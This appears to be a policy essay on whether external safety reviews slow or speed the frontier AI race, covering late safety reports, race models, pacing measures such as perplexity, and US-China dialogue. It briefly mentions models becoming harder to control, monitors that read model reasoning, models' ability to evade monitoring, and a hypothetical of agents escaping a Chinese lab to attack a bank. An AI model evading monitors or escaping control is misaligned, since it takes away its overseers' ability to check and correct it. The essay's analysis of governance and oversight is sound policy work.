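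OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was better than its predecessor at staying within limits on OpenAI's own tests, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse. UK AISI's less favourable result for GPT-6 Astra doesn't seem to have changed the decision to release it. In both decisions, OpenAI's own results seem to have counted for more than an outsider's, though two decisions at one company can't establish a rule. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May didn't lead Anthropic to withdraw any model either.

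### Releases that came before their safety reports

In the spring and summer of 2025, several developers released models before the public could see any findings. Google and xAI had both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which included a promise to be open about how they put their safety rules into practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, at first as an experimental model, and published a safety report about three weeks later. According to Obsolete, the report's first version was light on detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitment.

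xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the delay, but OpenAI itself had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, observed that each company could decide whether and when to publish such a report, as quoted in Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report*.

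The developer may have run its tests, but because the report came late, outsiders couldn't check this or warn users about a fault until millions of people were already using the model.

OpenAI's practice has improved since then. It published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the day it released each model, and the GPT-6 Astra card has sections on outside tests by UK AISI and Apollo. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, compared with 8 for GPT-5.5 in April. California's SB 53 has required a report with each new frontier model since January 2026.

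These examples don't show that Google and xAI, whose reports were late in 2025, have improved as much. Testing time hasn't lengthened everywhere either. UK AISI had only three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A report published on time lets readers see what the developer knew at launch, but it doesn't show that anything in it affected the release decision.

### Why successful reviews are hard to see

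No outside reviewer alone is publicly known to have stopped the release of a frontier model. The nearest case is Fable's suspension, but a government ordered it after the launch. Apollo advised against releasing a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic already knew was faulty.

If a review finding had ever kept a model from being released, the public would probably not have heard of it. OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under one extract, anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model is confidential, and the assessor needs OpenAI's written approval to publish it. If a finding persuaded OpenAI to abandon a model, the finding would stay confidential because the model was never released. Another extract ends the confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. CAISI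 has also tested models that remained unreleased, and nobody has said whether its results were a reason.

Reviews can also improve safety when the reviewer finds nothing. A developer that expects UK AISI to attack its safeguards has a reason to attack them itself first. The institute may then report few faults and seem to have achieved little, even though the developer fixed several because it expected the test. This effect is hard to measure by comparing developers that invite outside reviewers with those that don't, because companies that take safety seriously are more likely to invite them. Some of the difference between the two groups would come from the companies' own caution rather than from the reviews.

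Most accounts of these decisions come from the developers. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run that it postponed to January. METR's published findings didn't prompt this delay. The Associated Press noted that the company announced the delay only weeks after METR reported how fast it was accelerating, but Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a filing for investors on 26 October, ten days before METR published. METR could still have influenced the decision, because it had been working with the company since August.

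AI companies may withhold more models from the public. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never be released, according to Exame. If a company keeps such a model for its own use, outsiders may never learn whether it did so because of a reviewer's warning, a lack of computing power or a wish to hide the model from rivals.

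Before testers receive a model, the developer could give a third party a written list of its planned release date, its intended safeguards and every serious fault it knows about. After the launch, anyone could compare that list with what the company released. SecureBio's published dates already allow part of this comparison for one fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, but they don't show whether OpenAI knew about the fault when it handed over the model on 26 October.

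## Do these measures slow the race or speed it up?

A review can affect the race even if it never changes a release decision, because rivals can read it. A developer that learns how close its competitors are may relax or hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a mathematical model to work out which is more likely, and concluded that knowing more about everyone's abilities makes a race more dangerous, though this depends on how much the competitors already knew.

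### A race between two teams

In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

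Suppose two teams at *e* = 1 each have a capability that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level *s* of 1/2. If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and a win is worth *s* to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now one point more likely to end in disaster. Cutting safety therefore benefits the team only while *s* is above 1/2.

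If both teams know the gap *d* between them, the leader can be sure of winning only if its safety is no higher than *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety of 0.5. The other team can then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It will accept such a poor chance of success because the leader's success is worth nothing to it. If the leader instead lowers its safety to 0.3, its lead is secure, because the other team would have to give up all precautions just to draw level. The gap between two random capabilities averages 1/3, so the leader's safety also averages 1/3, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

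The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability. Its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

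In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but AI developers can't return to that state. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that research teams were effectively in it, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers test their own models constantly, so the effect of publishing capabilities is the difference between the last two columns. In the table, publishing either leaves the danger unchanged or reduces it, but it can increase the danger in other cases. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill matters more than cutting corners, publishing them raises the risk for two teams at *e* = 1 from 33% to 42%.

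Halving the enmity between two teams that know each other's capabilities reduces the risk from 67% to 42%, a larger change than publishing makes in any row of the table. The paper suggests reducing enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects and common aims. It also warns that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

None of these percentages is a forecast. In the model, the teams race only once, there is a single winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. The teams can't make binding agreements, and no regulator punishes a team that cuts corners. Real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from accidents that aren't catastrophic. The model also can't represent a discovery that makes AI safer without slowing its developer down.

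### Later models

Even in the original model, a team that knows it has a large lead can take precautions and still stay ahead. With two teams at *e* = 1, the gap exceeds 1/2 in one race out of four, and the leader then takes more precautions than it would have without knowing the gap. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager used a model in which the stronger team doesn't always win, and found that revealing capabilities had two opposing effects. Teams that learned they were close cut back on safety, while teams that learned they were far apart had less reason to. Publishing capabilities can therefore reduce the overall risk or increase it, depending on the race.

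*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) more clearly favours better information. It models a contest in which two parties hold out against each other at the risk of a disaster, and finds that more accurate information makes a peaceful end more likely. When the parties start equal, a small improvement in one party's information has half the effect of the same improvement for both. Higher stakes make a peaceful end less likely, because parties with more to gain hold out longer. The paper suggests patent races as one application. But a peaceful end requires one party to give way, and a developer that has spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres may not do so just because it learns that it is behind.

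*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) finds that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages governments to race. Moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause rational in more cases, since neither country can be sure that a sprint would succeed. A smaller prize for the winner also makes a pause easier to sustain. An alarming review might therefore encourage a pause by convincing governments that losing control of AI would be very costly, but it could also encourage racing by convincing them that superintelligence is within reach.

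*Racing to Ruin* (2026) concerns firms that keep scaling up a dangerous technology. When they doubt that their rivals are rational, a ruinous race may occur in every equilibrium. Firms may also race further if they can restart after stopping, because rivals can threaten to resume. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were all reversible. Outside evaluators might reduce this distrust by confirming that a rival has stopped, but they can't guarantee that it won't restart.

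### What a review tells rivals

In all these models, the information that matters is about capability or the stakes. Safety information works differently because if a review describes a better way to monitor agents, rivals can adopt it and become safer without slowing down much.

Capability information can cover how a developer makes progress or how fast it is moving. METR's November assessment of Anthropic withheld most of the information about methods but published its 1.9-fold estimate of speed. Such redactions do not reduce the danger in the race model, where teams cut corners because they know how they compare, even if they do not know how the others made their progress.

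It is unclear how rivals would react to news that a competitor is accelerating. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) summarises earlier theory in which firms compete hardest when they are close together, so a developer that learns it is far behind might ease off. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which observed people's choices, suggests that falling behind leads to less safe development. A lagging developer may be more willing to take risks even if it doesn't work harder.

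Evaluators could publish their safety findings but report a developer's speed only to a government or the parties to an agreement. That would give rivals less reason to hurry, but the public would have to decide whether AI development should slow down without knowing how fast it was going. If every developer had to report its speed, the most open company would at least not be the only one revealing its position. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of how its agents speed up its own research, argues for such a requirement.

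### How much progress fits into a review

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *T* days, its proportional increase over *t* days is 2^(*t*/*T*) − 1. Suppose it doubles every four months, slightly faster than UK AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. The last column shows a slower pace for comparison.

| Period | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
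|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's wait before a new model helps to improve its successors | 8% | 5% |
| 30 days, the longest review under the June order | 19% | 10% |
| 60 days, the shorter wait that Amodei proposes by law | 41% | 22% |
| 90 days, the longer wait that he proposes | 67% | 34% |

Four months may be too fast for ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do on real research. He points out that from June to October, the length of OpenAI's own tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecast from METR's chart.

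Growth on OpenAI's own work looks faster at lower reliability. OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of tasks they complete about 23% of the time at least doubled in seven months.

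A 30-day release review doesn't prevent the 19% growth, because the developer goes on training its next model while it waits. If every model has to wait 30 days, customers get each one a month later, but new models appear as often as before. The two firms in the example would also still race for first place, because whichever submitted its model first would launch first. But neither could get ahead by skipping the tests that the reviewers run, so a compulsory review can reduce the temptation to cut corners without slowing anybody's research.

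Requiring a developer to wait before using a new model to build the next one slows research. Suppose (with invented figures) that the developer needs 180 days to build the next model with help from an old one, but only 120 days with help from the new one. If it has to wait 90 days before using the new model, it does half the work in that time with the old one and the other half in 60 days with the new one. The work takes 150 days, 30 more than it would with no wait. A 14-day wait adds less than five days.

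Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he calls the optimistic assumption that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits would total 84 days, and the delay would be shorter still if older models kept the research going during them. Anthropic fairly describes its wait as an experiment and a small first step, but 14 days can't show how a company would cope with a month's delay to each model.

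### Developers outside the arrangements

Rules that slow some developers can help the ones they don't cover. The White House's vetting framework would exempt open-weight models, including Chinese ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note. The administration wanted to avoid security disasters without regulating so heavily that the United States lost the technology race to China. Open models usually lag several months behind the leading ones, so the exemption is unlikely to put them ahead. But a US company could avoid review by publishing its weights.

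Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposed law would also exempt smaller companies and apply only to frontier ones. Regulators would then have to notice when one of the smaller companies caught up.

A purely American arrangement would not bind Chinese developers. Suppose US developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers continue at their present speed. If the Americans halted, they would lose their lead in six months. If they worked at half the Chinese speed, they would keep it for a year, and at three-quarters, for two years. A modest slowdown can therefore keep the US ahead for longer than a halt would, though American models would also keep getting more powerful during that time.

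Amodei wants to slow development while protecting the lead over China through controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres, according to Diario TI. These restrictions might allow a longer slowdown at home, but they could also make an agreement harder to reach, since Beijing would be discussing restraint with a government trying to hold China's industry back.

### Rules that let a developer relax its safeguards

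A developer inside an arrangement can also reserve the right to loosen its commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards.

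That argument may be correct for each company on its own and still lead to a bad result. Suppose each of two firms has promised to keep a filter unless the other drops its own. Both can keep their filters indefinitely, but if one wrongly believes the other has dropped its filter, it may drop its own, and the other is then free to do the same. OpenAI's conditions make such a mistake less likely, because the company has to check the facts and make a public statement before it acts. An exempted open-weight model could start the same sequence without any mistake if it were dangerous enough and had no comparable safeguards.

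Here outside review could slow the race without revealing anything about either firm's speed. An evaluator with access to both firms could confirm that both filters were still running, so neither firm would have to guess about the other's. The evaluator's report would contain little besides safety information.

### A common measure of pace

Developers that want to slow down together need to agree on what they are slowing. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as the measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI scores each model on text kept out of its training, in this case the company's own code. The score, known as log-perplexity or loss, is lower when the predictions are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

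OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI well enough, for instance with a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's reasoning. He admits that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

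METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. Depending on the rate, a limit at 0.70 could therefore affect the next model or not affect any for years.

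Some explanations for the jump are less dramatic. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's account partly supports this, since it attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement. If gw is right, progress may slow again once the backlog runs out, and anyone who set limits by extrapolating from 2026 would misjudge how soon those limits would apply.

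Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve but gave three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit. One is that it misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, in which a higher capability score means a more capable model:

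| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3.

Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his warning that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the score got worse but the model didn't. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models won't act as humans intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

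These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using loss alongside other measurements and acknowledged that loss misses gains from reasoning. Kaplan also wants to track capability after training, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up research. The two companies' positions are closer than their exchange might suggest, but they haven't agreed on a figure or on who would enforce it.

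Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold at which California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model. A limit on training compute could therefore miss many of a leading developer's products.

Outside evaluators could make a shared measure much harder to cheat by keeping the test text secret and running the test themselves. They would need grey-box access to the probabilities a model gives each token. An embedded team could also check whether the company had changed its training to distort the score. Open-weight models would be the easiest to measure, because anyone can download them and run the test. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether open-weight developers or rival companies would accept a cap.

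### What developers have done so far

In the race models, a developer may speed up when it learns more about its rivals. When OpenAI published its scores, the first visible response was that other developers published theirs. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819, which it described as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are directly comparable because both models tokenize text the same way. Anthropic published its curve within weeks, though thezvi had expected a longer wait because securities law limits what a company can say just after selling shares.

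Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, which fits his account. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. Both effects seem real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

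Developers have copied each other's openness more readily than their restraint. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* announced in August that the company was slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs, and Anthropic later delayed its next model. But Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plans. Even Anthropic told prospective investors that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", thezvi reports.

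No developer is publicly known to have cut safety work because a review revealed a rival's progress. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a company that did so would be unlikely to announce it, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed had been public for only a month by early December.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement that included Chinese developers would need their government's involvement. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government is publicly known to have accepted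 a limit on development.

An incident channel is a sensible place to start because it mostly carries safety information. If agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked an American bank, a quick explanation could keep Washington from treating it as an act of war, and it wouldn't have to reveal how capable the laboratory's best model was. But the channel can't show whether either side is keeping to a limit. Amodei considers secret non-compliance a central problem for any agreement with an authoritarian government, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

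The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but didn't agree to limit their strategic missiles until 1972. By then, each could count the other's launch sites by satellite without having to trust the other's word. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't measure a model's loss or tell whether the computers are training a new model or serving customers. Checking a limit on AI would probably require inspectors with access to the developers' systems. American companies have only begun to give evaluators that access at home, and they chose the evaluators themselves.
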